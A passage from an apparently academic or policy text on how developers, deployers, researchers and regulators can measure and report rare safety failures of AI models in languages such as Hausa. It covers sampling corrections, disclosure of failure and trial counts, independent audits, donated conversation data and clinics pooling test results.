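Only developers can replay their private conversations to a new model or count the failures in them by language. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the extra sampling. A developer could use this method for Hausa and publish the number of conversations and failures without releasing any private text. Few developers report these counts. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one harm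 rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

A deployer can ask the developer for these counts, the grader's accuracy in the users' language, and notice before the model changes. A small service has little bargaining power, but it can ask several developers and consider their answers when choosing one. A regulator could require a developer to let an independent auditor run an agreed grader on private traffic.

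Researchers without access to a developer's data can use public conversations or ask Hausa speakers to donate theirs. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat from donated conversations. Williams and colleagues caution that public ChatGPT conversations may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, and that nobody has shown that such data can predict how agents behave.

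Small services that use the same model could also pool their test results. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the hospital guidance, includes a similar form of sharing, in which AI safety events are reported confidentially to independent organisations. Ten clinics with 30 clean conversations each would together have the 300 needed to claim "below 1%", provided that their patients and products were alike. They should check this before combining the numbers, given the differences between hospitals that used the same sepsis model.
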